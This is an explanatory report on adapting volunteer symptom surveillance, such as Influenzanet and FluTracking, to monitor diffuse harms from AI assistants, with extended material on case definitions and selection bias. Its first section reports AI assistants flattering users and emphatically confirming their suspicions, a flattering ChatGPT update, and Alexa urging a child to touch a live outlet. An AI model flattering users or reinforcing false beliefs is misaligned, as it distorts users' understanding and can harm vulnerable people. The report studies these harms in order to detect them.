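# Volunteer reporting as a way to detect diffuse harms from AI assistants: lessons from disease surveillance

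## What would public monitoring of AI assistants have to detect?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that members of the public use directly. According to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), by June 2026 OpenAI was reporting over 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and a survey had found that 52 percent of Americans used a chatbot every week. The companies that run AI assistants can study users' conversations, but outsiders mostly can't. One way to narrow that gap is public monitoring, which means asking volunteers what is happening to them when they use these products and looking for patterns in their answers.

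Public health has about two decades of experience with volunteer reporting. Since the winter of 2003/04, volunteers have answered short weekly questionnaires about their symptoms, first in the Netherlands and Belgium and later in many other countries. Their answers let epidemiologists follow influenza without waiting for sick people to see a doctor. How much of this experience applies to AI assistants depends first on the kind of harm a monitor has to detect.

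### Diffuse harm

Some harms can be recognised from a single report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, including a "penny challenge" in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa encouraged a child to touch a live electrical outlet. This incident was acute. It happened at a particular moment and put a particular child in danger, and anyone who hears about it can see what went wrong.

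A diffuse harm is too small, slow or ambiguous to recognise in a single case, so people can detect it only by counting many cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme version, in which an effect is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them.

One harm that monitoring would have to detect is flattery. AI assistants tend to agree with their users, which can harden a false belief. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated rater on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It rated 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In these conversations, the most common problem was that the assistant emphatically confirmed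 what the user already suspected, and the suspicions usually grew as the conversation went on. It seldom made things up. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like these daily. They cluster in personal topics, but if they were spread evenly across users, someone who had one conversation a day would encounter one only every three and a half years.

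Emotional dependence grows over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues use a scale for it that runs from habitual checking and mild discomfort when the assistant is unavailable to being unable to get through the day without it. Jiao and colleagues discuss a fourteen-year-old who became attached to a chatbot persona on the companion service Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold.

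The third example, possibly the most common, is slightly worse advice given to millions of people. To use invented figures, suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers to questions about medicines from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. A user who asks 50 such questions a year now gets 1.1 wrong answers instead of 1.0, which is one extra mistake per decade and too few for any user to notice. Across a million questions a day, the same update adds 2,000 wrong answers to the usual 20,000. If errors fall independently, chance moves that daily total by only about 140 in either direction, so anyone able to count the errors would see the change on the first day.

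Individuals can't easily tell whether an AI assistant has harmed them. People grow lonely, fall out with relatives, act on bad advice and take up strange beliefs without any help from software, so a person who has done all this while using ChatGPT can't know whether it would have happened anyway. Cause may also run the other way, since distress leads some people to use the chatbot. Often there is no clear starting date. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, describes a "relational drift" in which someone begins with ordinary tasks and gradually starts asking for advice about life. Sharma and colleagues add that the effects can compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that the belief helped to create, perhaps without noticing.

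So a monitor has to count, and a bare count is hard to read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that the raw number of incidents mixes at least three things: how much people use a system, how often use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. Many of the same troubles also occur without AI. Put together, roughly:

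*N* = *E* × (*b* + *h*) × *p*

Here *N* is the number of reports, and *E* is the exposure, meaning the amount of use measured in people, conversations or time. The problem occurs at rate *b* without the assistant, the assistant adds *h* to that rate, and *p* is the share of cases that someone reports. Only *h* shows whether the assistant is harmful, but *N* can double while *h* stays at zero if twice as many people sign up or a newspaper story prompts more people to write in.

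The baseline is the level of reports to expect when nothing unusual is happening. For example, myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, also occurs in unvaccinated people, so reports of it after vaccination mean little until someone compares them with its usual frequency. Reports after COVID-19 vaccination did stand out from that baseline, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as a model for AI.

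The number of people using each assistant matters just as much. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, had gathered almost 450 reports of AI-linked delusions by mid-2026, and Mills Rodrigo writes that most involve ChatGPT. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, while Claude has 18 to 30 million by outside estimates. There would be far more reports about ChatGPT than about Claude even if a conversation with either carried the same risk.

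### Three ways to collect reports

Health agencies have three models that a monitor of AI assistants might copy.

In participatory surveillance, volunteers regularly report any symptoms they have, and also report when they have none. *Public health for the people* (Wójcik, Brownstein and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the systems then running in 13 countries, among them Influenzanet, a family of European influenza surveys. Volunteers register, give some background, and then get a weekly email asking about symptoms. They count as ill if their symptoms meet a case definition, a fixed rule such as "fever and cough".

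Syndromic surveillance monitors symptoms or other early signs before a diagnosis is confirmed. *Data and Digital Solutions to Support Surveillance Strategies* includes patterns of behaviour among these signs. Much of the data, such as the reasons for visits that emergency departments record, is already collected for other purposes, so patients don't have to volunteer or even know about the surveillance. Wójcik and colleagues also call participatory systems, which do rely on volunteers, inherently syndromic, because none of those they reviewed uses laboratory tests.

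In spontaneous reporting, people report only when they believe something has gone wrong. The standard American example is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two federal health agencies run together. Such a system is fairly cheap to run because the agency mostly waits for reports, and it can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar system for AI, but acknowledge that many events go unreported, sometimes even where reporting is compulsory.

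| Model | What it collects | From whom | Does it record people with nothing to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory surveillance | Answers to a short, regular symptom questionnaire | Registered volunteers | Yes, "no symptoms" is an answer |
| Syndromic surveillance | Early signs in health data, such as reasons for emergency visits | Whoever appears in the data source | Partly: it includes visits for other reasons, but not people who stay at home |
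| Spontaneous reporting | Accounts of suspected harm | Anyone who suspects it and takes the trouble to report | No |

For diffuse harm, the last column matters most. If 300 of 10,000 volunteers report a problem this week, the rate among them is 3 percent, which can be compared with next week's rate. Three hundred spontaneous reports don't give a rate, because we don't know how many people could have reported. Spontaneous reports also require someone to notice the harm and blame the assistant for it, and diffuse harms are the ones people fail to notice or can't attribute. But the questionnaire can detect only what its designers thought to ask about, and with a new technology they may well have thought of the wrong things. That is a fair argument for also keeping a channel open for spontaneous reports.

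### What news-based databases leave out

The best-known public records of AI harm are incident databases compiled largely from the news, and they follow none of these models. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. A monitor run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident.

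Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter such a database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, and then to recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to exist and survive, and it has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses multiply across the filters. To use made-up numbers, a harm with a 90 percent chance of passing each filter gets into the database 53 percent of the time, while one with a 50 percent chance at each gets in less than 2 percent of the time. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user, which goes viral and draws a company statement, is much more likely to get in than a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Hardening beliefs and growing dependence mostly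 go undetected or are not recognised as AI failures.

Definitions account for some of the loss. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two databases and notes among its limitations that both define an incident as a single event, which one requires to be "sudden". But definitions can't explain all of it, since Paeth and colleagues, who help run the AI Incident Database, say that it does accept harms to society at large when these can be found. The dependence on journalism probably matters more. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, observe that the press favours surprising or controversial stories, that only a very small fraction of reported incidents reach the database, and that these come almost exclusively from English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large, English-speaking AI companies are over-represented.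 Submissions also come from few people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, mostly by passing on articles they had read.

Jiao and colleagues classified 316 of their 1,331 incidents involving children as sexualisation, much of it fake nude images, and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They warn against reading these counts as a ranking of harms, because dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. Their coding scheme also had categories for desensitisation in the child and the erosion of service quality in society. No incidents fell into either category, but it would be rash to conclude that these harms never happen.

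Social media is quicker than the press, and users' complaints there helped expose a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025. But social media has a similar bias. Dai and colleagues note that the flattery in that update, unlike most flaws, was easy to turn into a funny or infuriating post.

### Where the comparison with disease is weak

Mengesha and colleagues defend the comparison with epidemiology by arguing that AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size, that exposure is hard to measure, and that reporting is patchy. This seems right, and it is why case definitions and rates are worth borrowing. But three differences limit how much AI monitoring can borrow from epidemiology.

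Most AI harms, such as emotional dependence, have no laboratory test. The volunteers in an influenza survey don't take one either, but epidemiologists can compare the survey's curve with laboratory results. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists the shortage of good ground truth, meaning an independent and more trustworthy measurement to check against, among the barriers practitioners face. Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their automated ratings came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, which suggests the automated rater is reliable, but the humans were also judging transcripts and couldn't see what happened to the user either. Some harms are easier to check, such as a wrong dose, which a pharmacist can look up in a reference book.

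The product also changes without notice. A company can alter its assistant for every user within days, while a new influenza strain takes time to spread from person to person. An earlier baseline may therefore describe a different product. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations became more common in feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, about when Anthropic released two new models. They could not tell whether the models caused the increase, because the mix of people giving feedback, or their trust in AI, might also have changed.

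Finally, the user may not regard the effect as harmful. Unlike a fever, agreement is pleasant to many people, and Claude users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to conversations in general. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users welcomed its flattery as emotional support, while others lost faith in their own work once they realised the praise had been empty. Some of the contented users may in fact be better off. Sharma and colleagues try to allow for this by measuring harm against the user's own values. They did find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, but they concede that high approval could reflect a real wish to defer. A weekly question such as "Did your assistant harm you?" would therefore miss many of the people it is most important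 to reach. Influenza surveys ask volunteers about fever and cough rather than whether they have influenza. Similarly, a survey of AI users could ask about things they can observe without judging the assistant, such as hours of use, sleep, or time spent with friends.

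## How does a volunteer symptom-reporting system work?

Influenzanet, a group of European surveys, uses volunteers' answers about fever and cough to calculate a weekly rate of illness. The founders of its first survey, the Dutch and Belgian Great Influenza Survey, wanted to explain science to the public and interest students in it. By 2013 Influenzanet had spread to ten countries. Koppeschaar, Colizza and colleagues (2017), in *Influenzanet*, describe the procedure these countries share.

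### From registration to feedback

Anyone who lives in a participating country can register on its national website. New volunteers fill in an intake questionnaire about themselves, their health and their habits, and give the postcodes of their home and workplace. They update their answers each season. The system stores the answers under a unique identifier so that epidemiologists can follow the same person over several winters. Volunteers can also report for other people in their household, which brings in children and elderly relatives.

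Every week, volunteers get an email newsletter reminding them to fill in a short questionnaire. It asks which symptoms they have had since their last visit to the website, and they can answer "none". FluSurvey, the British system, lists 22 symptoms. It also asks volunteers to score their health from 0 to 100 and to say how many social contacts they had in the past 24 hours. *Monitoring influenza-like symptoms in the UK through participatory surveillance* (Green, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time to finish was 16 seconds in the winter of 2023–24 and 32 seconds a year later. In the first winter, only people with symptoms had to answer the question about contacts, which may explain part of the difference.

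Volunteers who report symptoms then answer follow-up questions about when the symptoms started and whether they came on suddenly. They also report whether they took medicine, missed work or school, or saw a doctor, and what came of the visit. These answers describe illness that mostly doesn't appear in medical records. Green and colleagues counted 1,868 episodes of influenza-like illness over two winters, and the person contacted a health service in only 14 percent of them. Yet among people in work or education, 47 percent of episodes led to missed days.

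In return, the volunteers find out whether their symptoms might be influenza-like illness. They can also follow the national curve on the website and read articles by science journalists in the newsletter.

### What counts as a case

Influenza-like illness is a set of symptoms resembling those of influenza, and epidemiologists count cases without a laboratory test. A case definition specifies which symptoms qualify, and Influenzanet has used two.

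The broad one comes from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an agency of the European Union. It requires:

- a sudden onset of symptoms;
- at least one of fever or feverishness, malaise, headache and muscle pain;
- at least one of cough, sore throat and shortness of breath.

The narrower definition requires a sudden onset, a measured temperature of at least 38 °C, a headache or muscle pain, and a cough or sore throat. Influenzanet developed it because the first seasons' questionnaires left out some symptoms on ECDC's list and volunteers could report a fever only if they had taken their temperature. Someone who suddenly develops a headache and a sore throat but no fever is a case under the ECDC definition but not under the narrower one.

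The choice involves a trade-off between sensitivity, the share of people with influenza whom the definition catches, and specificity, the share of people without influenza whom it leaves out. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 volunteers have influenza. A broad definition with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would catch 18 of them, along with 49 people who have something else. A strict definition with 50 percent sensitivity and 99.5 percent specificity would catch only 10 of them, but with just five false cases. In a week with no influenza at all, the broad definition would still produce 50 cases and the strict one five. (All these figures are invented.)

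The share of sick people who see a doctor depends on how "sick" is defined, as data from Danish volunteers show. In the 2013–14 season, 413 of their illnesses met the ECDC definition, and 92 of those (22 percent) led to a doctor's visit. Only 97 met the fever definition, and 33 of those (34 percent) led to a visit. Every case that meets the fever definition also meets the ECDC definition, so if both counts cover the same volunteers, the other 316 illnesses were less feverish and perhaps milder, and 59 of them (19 percent) led to a visit.

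A narrower definition may not always select sicker people. Koppeschaar and colleagues report that the definition Danish doctors used yielded 192 cases and a share of only 16 percent. Habits and laws also matter. Among Belgian volunteers who met the fever definition, 71 percent saw a health professional, possibly because Belgian employers can demand a medical certificate within 24 hours.

Different definitions can be used at the same time in one country. RIVM's *Surveillance of acute respiratory infections in the Netherlands* (2026) explains that the Dutch volunteer survey used the ECDC definition in the winter of 2025/26, while the doctors in the official sample counted only patients with a fever of at least 38 °C. Influenzanet guards against this kind of confusion by keeping each volunteer's individual symptoms, so that analysts can apply another definition later. They couldn't do this if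 a survey recorded only a verdict, such as "probably influenza".

Anyone monitoring AI assistants would have to make the same choice. The symptom "stayed up later than intended talking to a chatbot" might catch most people who are becoming dependent, along with many who aren't. "Missed work because of a chatbot" would catch far fewer of both.

### From reports to a rate

Leal Neto (2023) points out in *Enabling Multicentric Participatory Disease Surveillance for Global Health Enhancement* that reports of "no symptoms" provide a denominator for the rate of symptoms. A missing report is a poor substitute, because the volunteer may be healthy, on holiday or tired of the survey.

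Illness prompts people to take part. Koppeschaar and colleagues suspect that people without symptoms may think the survey isn't meant for them, and Wójcik and colleagues note that first-time participants are more likely to be ill than people who have reported before. Green and colleagues therefore left out each volunteer's first week when calculating one version of the FluSurvey rate. This bias would probably be worse for AI assistants, since someone might well sign up in the week a chatbot upset them.

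Influenzanet also sets a minimum for active participants, who must complete at least three symptom questionnaires in a season. Koppeschaar and colleagues don't justify the number, but its purpose is fairly clear. Someone who registers with a fever, reports it and never returns adds a case but almost no healthy weeks to compare it with. After three reports, analysts have some evidence that the person also answers when well, and they can begin to tell a new illness from a continuing one. The choice of three is a convention, and Green and colleagues required only two reports when they counted episodes of illness.

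This example, again with invented figures, shows how analysts might calculate one week's rate. After they remove duplicates, 1,050 volunteers have reported. Fifty are reporting for the first time, and eight of those meet the ECDC definition. The other 1,000 include 700 with no symptoms, 260 with symptoms that don't meet the definition, and 40 who meet it. Ten of the 40 already had the same illness last week, so 30 are new cases. Nine of the new cases also meet the fever definition.

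| What the analyst counts | Cases | Volunteers | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who meets the ECDC definition | 48 | 1,050 | 46 |
| The same, without first reports | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |
| New cases only | 30 | 1,000 | 30 |
| New cases under the fever definition | 9 | 1,000 | 9 |

The first two rows give prevalence, which includes people still ill from the week before, and the last two give incidence, the rate of new cases. FluSurvey's weekly rate is a prevalence. To count separate episodes, Green and colleagues merged reports from consecutive weeks. If a volunteer had skipped a week, they treated two reports as one illness when the start dates were within about three days of each other and no more than three weeks had passed.

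All four rates are valid, but it would be a mistake to compare 30 from one week with 46 from another. Suppose that half of the 700 healthy volunteers get bored and stop replying. The 40 people who are ill are then 40 out of 650, and prevalence appears to jump from 40 to 62 per 1,000 although nobody else has fallen ill.

Figures for the most recent week are always provisional because some volunteers reply late. Germany's survey, GrippeWeb, accepts reports for up to four weeks. RKI, the public health institute that runs it, initially counted 9,978 reports for the second week of 2026, when weekly totals usually reached about 12,800 after late replies were added (RKI, 2026).

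### How FluTracking grew

Australia's FluTracking, which started in 2006, asks far less of its volunteers. *Insights From Flutracking* (Dalton, Carlson and colleagues, 2017) describes its methods in thirteen tips. The founders had read about a Swedish telephone survey that asked people whether they'd had influenza the week before, and thought a website could do the same continuously and for less money. They emailed about 7,000 employees of a regional health service, and 400 people took part in the first year. By 2016, more than 26,000 took part every week.

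FluTracking emails volunteers a survey link on Monday morning. In 2016 the first screen asked only about cough, fever and vaccination. Volunteers with both cough and fever were then asked about sore throat, time off work and medical care, while everyone else was finished in under five seconds. FluTracking defines a case as fever plus cough, so it can't recalculate its figures under the ECDC definition. Others had urged the founders to add symptoms so that their results would match national and international definitions, but the founders doubted that the small gain in accuracy was worth a longer survey.

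They were equally strict about background data, and collected only what they had immediate plans to analyse. They didn't ask for volunteers' sex until 2012. Once they did, they found that many more women than men took part, and that men were more likely to come back each year. Because of this rule, nobody can correct the data from earlier seasons for an imbalance between the sexes.

Much of the growth came from volunteers recruiting their friends, which typically added more than 1,000 people a year. In one experiment, the founders sent 1,000 emails asking volunteers to invite "friends" and another 1,000 asking them to invite "3 friends". The specific request brought in 182 people, compared with 79 for the vague one.

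Employers were harder to recruit. The team telephoned about 500 organisations a year, and about 30 agreed to pass on an invitation. But a willing health department could raise participation substantially. In South Australia, a newsletter link sent to health staff raised participation from 197 to 2,189 within a week. In Tasmania, the director of public health promoted the survey personally, and at the peak about one in 250 Tasmanians took part.

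In recruiting volunteers, a link to the website seems to matter more than the size of the audience. After a radio interview with about 10,000 listeners, four people joined within the hour. An online newspaper's interactive map sent more than 4,000 visitors to the website in 2016. The founders also replaced passwords with a unique coded link sent to each volunteer every week. In 2008 they let volunteers answer for their households, which raised average weekly participation by 45 percent.

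FluTracking has never paid its volunteers. Thirty people who had taken part for six years told the team in interviews that the survey was quick and that they felt they were doing something useful. People who had left might have given other answers. Apart from the test of invitations, most of the tips are based on before-and-after counts or the founders' judgement.

The two systems offer different evidence on feedback to volunteers. Koppeschaar and colleagues consider the newsletter a cornerstone of participation. But in August 2015, when Australians completed 116,773 FluTracking surveys, the maps of results had only 2,670 unique page views and the weekly report had 454. Perhaps volunteers like to know that the results exist even if they don't read them. Neither team compared volunteers who got feedback with volunteers who didn't.

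### How many volunteers stay

Most participants in these surveys keep reporting. In the Dutch survey's 29-week season of 2013–14, 9,479 of 12,985 participants (73 percent) completed more than 20 questionnaires. Over the first ten seasons, an average of 76 percent of active participants in the Netherlands and 69 percent in Portugal returned the following winter.

In Australia, 78 percent of the people who answered at least once in the first month of the 2015 season completed at least 90 percent of the 26 surveys. More than 60 percent of those who joined in 2011 were still taking part five years later. FluSurvey's median participant reported in 18 of 25 weeks in 2023–24 and in 15 of 20 the following winter.

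These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Australian figure for 2015 leaves out people who joined after the first month and the Dutch return rate covers only people who had already filed three reports. Other systems did worse. Atkins, Harikar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 26 systems in *What are the characteristics of participatory surveillance systems for influenza-like-illness?* and mention one app, Mi Gripe, where more than half of the users sent no reports. Only eight of the 26 systems reported doing anything to retain participants.

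### Which systems still run

Several of the older surveys are still running, and FluTracking has kept growing. It had 45,068 participants in the week to 2 August 2026, according to the Immunisation Coalition's *Influenza Statistics* (2026). RKI reported in February that GrippeWeb averaged about 13,000 reports a week in the 2025/26 season.

FluSurvey is much smaller than it used to be. In 2015–16, 5,134 people in the United Kingdom completed at least three questionnaires, but in 2024–25 only 2,273 completed at least one. The survey moved to a new website in October 2023 and existing volunteers were asked to register again, so some may have dropped out. The UK Health Security Agency still runs the survey and added its weekly rate to the national data dashboard in December 2025.

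In the Netherlands, the public health institute RIVM has run a survey called Infectieradar since March 2020, using questions aligned with Influenzanet's. Since 2022 some volunteers have also taken their own nose and throat swabs for laboratory testing, which the early surveys lacked. RIVM now asks about 200 people a week to do so if they report symptoms. Dutch doctors stopped reporting influenza-like illness in week 9 of 2026, so the survey has outlasted the count that people used to check it, although doctors still report other respiratory infections and send in swabs.

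The pandemic brought in many volunteers. Flu News Europe's *Primary care data* (2021) recorded 68,937 active Influenzanet participants in eight countries in one week of April 2021, more than half of them in a single country. Some government surveys set up for COVID-19 didn't last. The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Infection Survey ran from April 2020 to March 2023, and *What Different Surveillance Systems Tell Us About Winter Respiratory Illness in England* (Munro, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) had only one winter of data from its successor.

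Lack of money is the best-documented reason for closure. A European Union research project paid for Influenzanet's expansion into six more countries between 2009 and 2013, and Koppeschaar and colleagues warned that the system would need continued funding, even though it costs little compared with doctors' networks. New Zealand's branch of FluTracking lost its funding despite its low cost. It surveyed about 40,000 people and received an average of 30,000 responses a week in 2024. RNZ's *Plan to ditch flu tracking tool will leave big data gap* (2025) reported that the Ministry of Health decided not to renew the contract, which cost about $57,000 a year, because it needed to find savings. That is less than four cents per response, not counting staff in New Zealand. The survey didn't run in 2026.

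The ministry said it would rely on other sources, such as calls to Healthline, a telephone advice service. Craig Dalton, who created FluTracking, called the closure a blow to researchers but "not a disaster". The epidemiologist Michael Baker was more critical, because no other New Zealand system covered people who hadn't seen a doctor or gone to hospital. Some of those people do call Healthline, but only if they feel ill enough, and it gets no weekly reports from people without symptoms.

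## Who volunteers, and how far does that distort the results?

Symptom surveys reach people who never see a doctor, but some people are much more likely to sign up than others. Selection bias arises when participants differ from everyone else in what the survey measures. An influenza survey with too many women can still estimate influenza rates accurately if women catch it about as often as men. But a survey about chatbots and loneliness that mostly attracts lonely people will overstate loneliness no matter how many people take part.

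### Who joins an influenza survey, and who stays

In *The representativeness of a European multi-center network for influenza-like-illness participatory surveillance*, Cantarelli, Debin and colleagues (2014) compared Influenzanet's volunteers with official statistics in seven countries. The comparison covered 25,481 active participants from the winter of 2011–12, each with at least three reports.

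Women made up 56.8 percent of these participants and 50.9 percent of the population. But most volunteers in Belgium and Italy were men, and in Portugal the share of women matched the population's. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that women's greater interest in health information raises their share of volunteers, while men's noticeably higher internet use in those three countries lowers it. A survey's subject and its medium can therefore skew the sample in opposite directions, and a survey about AI could easily end up with too many men.

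The volunteers were also older than average. Dutch participants had a mean age of 51.6, compared with 40.8 in the population. Across the network, there were too many people aged 40 to 69 and too few under 30 or over 70. Lack of internet access may explain the shortage of people over 70, but nearly all people in their twenties were online every week, so those who didn't take part probably weren't interested in influenza.

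Smokers were underrepresented among participants in every country except France. People with diabetes were underrepresented in Sweden, Portugal, Italy and the United Kingdom, but not in the other three countries. Only France, Portugal and Sweden had education figures that allowed a comparison, and the gap there was very large. In Portugal, 80 percent of participants aged 15 to 64 had a higher education, compared with 16 percent of the population. Only 6 percent of Swedish participants lived alone, compared with 39 percent of Swedes. That gap would matter more for AI assistants than for influenza, because a monitor with it would miss many of the people who might come to depend on a chatbot for company.

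One remedy is to invite people at random. *Evaluation of an Internet-Based Monitoring System for Influenza-Like Illness in Sweden* (Rehn, Carnahan and colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt at this in the winter of 2012–13, when researchers drew 2,511 people from the population register and invited them by post. Only 166 (6.6 percent) joined. Another 2,486 people took part without such an invitation, most of whom had heard about the survey in the media or joined the year before. The table compares the two groups. Its education figures exclude people whose education is unknown.

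| | Self-recruited | Invited | Swedish population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| Under 18 | 3% | 12% | 19% |
| 65 or older | 7% | 11% | 19% |
| More than 15 years of education | 55% | 42% | 19% |
| Median reports in the season | 13 | 21 | |

The invitations nearly corrected the imbalance in sex and reduced the one in age, but did much less for education. The people who accepted were also more likely to keep reporting. In the last week of the season, 73 percent of them sent a report, compared with 45 percent of those who signed up on their own. But 93 percent of those invited never took part, so the invited group was still made up of volunteers, and the difference may reflect the kind of person who accepts more than the effect of being invited.

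The imbalance grows as the season goes on. Bajardi, Vespignani and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of Follow-Up Participation in the Internet-Based European Influenza Surveillance Platform Influenzanet*, looked at which of 22,968 volunteers were still reporting one to two months after their first questionnaire. People aged 15 to 30 had 0.30 times the odds of staying that people in their fifties had. If 80 percent of the older group stayed, for example, about 55 percent of the younger group would. The odds were 20 percent lower for people whose education ended with secondary school than for graduates, and 36 percent lower for smokers than for non-smokers. They were also 20 percent lower for people with a chronic illness, who are among those most at risk from influenza. Men and women were equally likely to stay.

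How people hear about a survey may also affect whether they keep reporting. In *Association between Recruitment Methods and Attrition in Internet-Based Studies* (2014), Bajardi, Paolotti and colleagues examined the seven Influenzanet surveys and two studies of pregnant women. In eight of the nine, people who had learned of the study online seemed less likely to keep reporting than people who had learned of it through newspapers, broadcasts or leaflets. In the United Kingdom, 36 percent of the online recruits stayed, compared with 73 percent of the others. In France, though, the online recruits stayed longer, and the pooled result is compatible with no difference. The organisers of a monitor for AI assistants would be tempted to recruit almost entirely online, so they should record how each volunteer heard about it.

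These problems are typical. Atkins and colleagues rated 90 percent of influenza systems poor on representativeness, apparently counting only systems whose representativeness was assessed in the studies they reviewed. Even so, the curve of illness among the Swedish volunteers roughly resembled the curve from a separate system that invited its members at random. Rehn and colleagues infer that whatever makes people join has little to do with their risk of influenza-like illness. Even if this is true of influenza, it can't be assumed for emotional dependence or false beliefs.

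### How a small correlation becomes a large error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error that selection causes. Suppose an AI assistant has *N* users, of whom *n* answer a survey. For each user, let *Y* be 1 if the user has the problem in question and 0 if not, and let *R* be 1 if the user answers and 0 if not. The average of *R* over all users is then *f* = *n*/*N*, the fraction who answer.

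The survey's estimate is the average of *Y* among the people who answered. This equals the average of *R* × *Y* over all users, divided by the average of *R*. To get the error, subtract the true share, which is the average of *Y* over all users:

error = [average(*RY*) − average(*R*) × average(*Y*)] / average(*R*)

The part in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*. A covariance equals the correlation between two variables, *ρ*, times the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), because *R* is always 0 or 1. Dividing by *f* leaves √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is the same as √((*N* − *n*)/*n*). So:

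error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

The error is the correlation between taking part and having the problem, times a factor for how many people are missing, times *σ*, the standard deviation of *Y*, which measures how much users differ from one another. This equation follows from algebra alone and holds for any survey, as long as people answer truthfully.

If 50,000 of 200 million users volunteer, the middle factor is √3,999, or about 63. If a problem affects 10 percent of all users, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 63 × 0.3, or about 0.095, so the survey's estimate would be 19.5 percent, nearly twice the true share. The usual margin of error, which allows only for chance, would be about a third of a percentage point, so the result would look very precise.

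Ten users picked at random, all of whom answered honestly, would typically give an estimate about as close to the truth as the 50,000 answers do. A random sample of *m* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*m*, and setting this equal to the error above gives *m* = *n* / ((*N* − *n*) × *ρ*²), which comes to 10.

A correlation of 0.005 is not negligible when so few people take part. If users were picked at random, the correlation would typically be about 1/√*N*, or 0.00007, some 70 times smaller. In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that about one in 2,050 affected users volunteers, compared with one in 4,470 of the others, so affected users are a little more than twice as likely to take part. The next table shows the results for other ratios, with the same 50,000 volunteers and the same true share of 10 percent.

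| Affected users' chance of volunteering, relative to other users | Correlation | Share the survey reports | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.0025 | 5.3% | 40 |
| 1.1 times | 0.0005 | 10.9% | 1,100 |
| 1.5 times | 0.0023 | 14.3% | 49 |
| 2.2 times | 0.005 | 19.5% | 10 |

Affected users could plausibly be more or less likely to volunteer than unaffected users. One user might sign up because a chatbot's flattery made them angry, while another who was flattered might have no complaint and ignore the invitation. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind doesn't correct this distortion. If a second campaign brings in another 50,000 people and affected users are still 2.2 times as likely to join, the survey's estimate will still be 19.5 percent, with a smaller margin of error.

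Meng's example is the American presidential election of 2016. Using a large pre-election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. In a survey that large, the same correlation arises if Trump's supporters are only about 10 percent less likely than others to have their preference recorded. It would therefore be wrong to apply 0.005 to AI assistants as a typical value. The ratio in the first column of the table is easier to think about, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the true share.

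### A quarter of a million answers a week

COVID-19 vaccination offered a rare chance to measure the error, because health authorities counted the doses. From April 2020 to June 2022, Facebook invited a random sample of its active US users to take a survey run by Carnegie Mellon University. About 250,000 people responded each week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of this survey and two other online surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

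By May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccination was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round was 14 points too high. The polling company Ipsos ran the smallest of the three surveys, with about 1,000 answers per round. Its estimate was off by about four points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruits people by post from a list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to those who have neither. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers were less useful for estimating vaccination in April than 10 answers from a true random sample.

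A small, carefully designed survey isn't always much better. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applied the same method in India, where the Facebook survey's 25,000 weekly answers were as accurate as a random sample of about two. A designed survey with a median of 2,700 answers was as accurate as a random sample of about nine.

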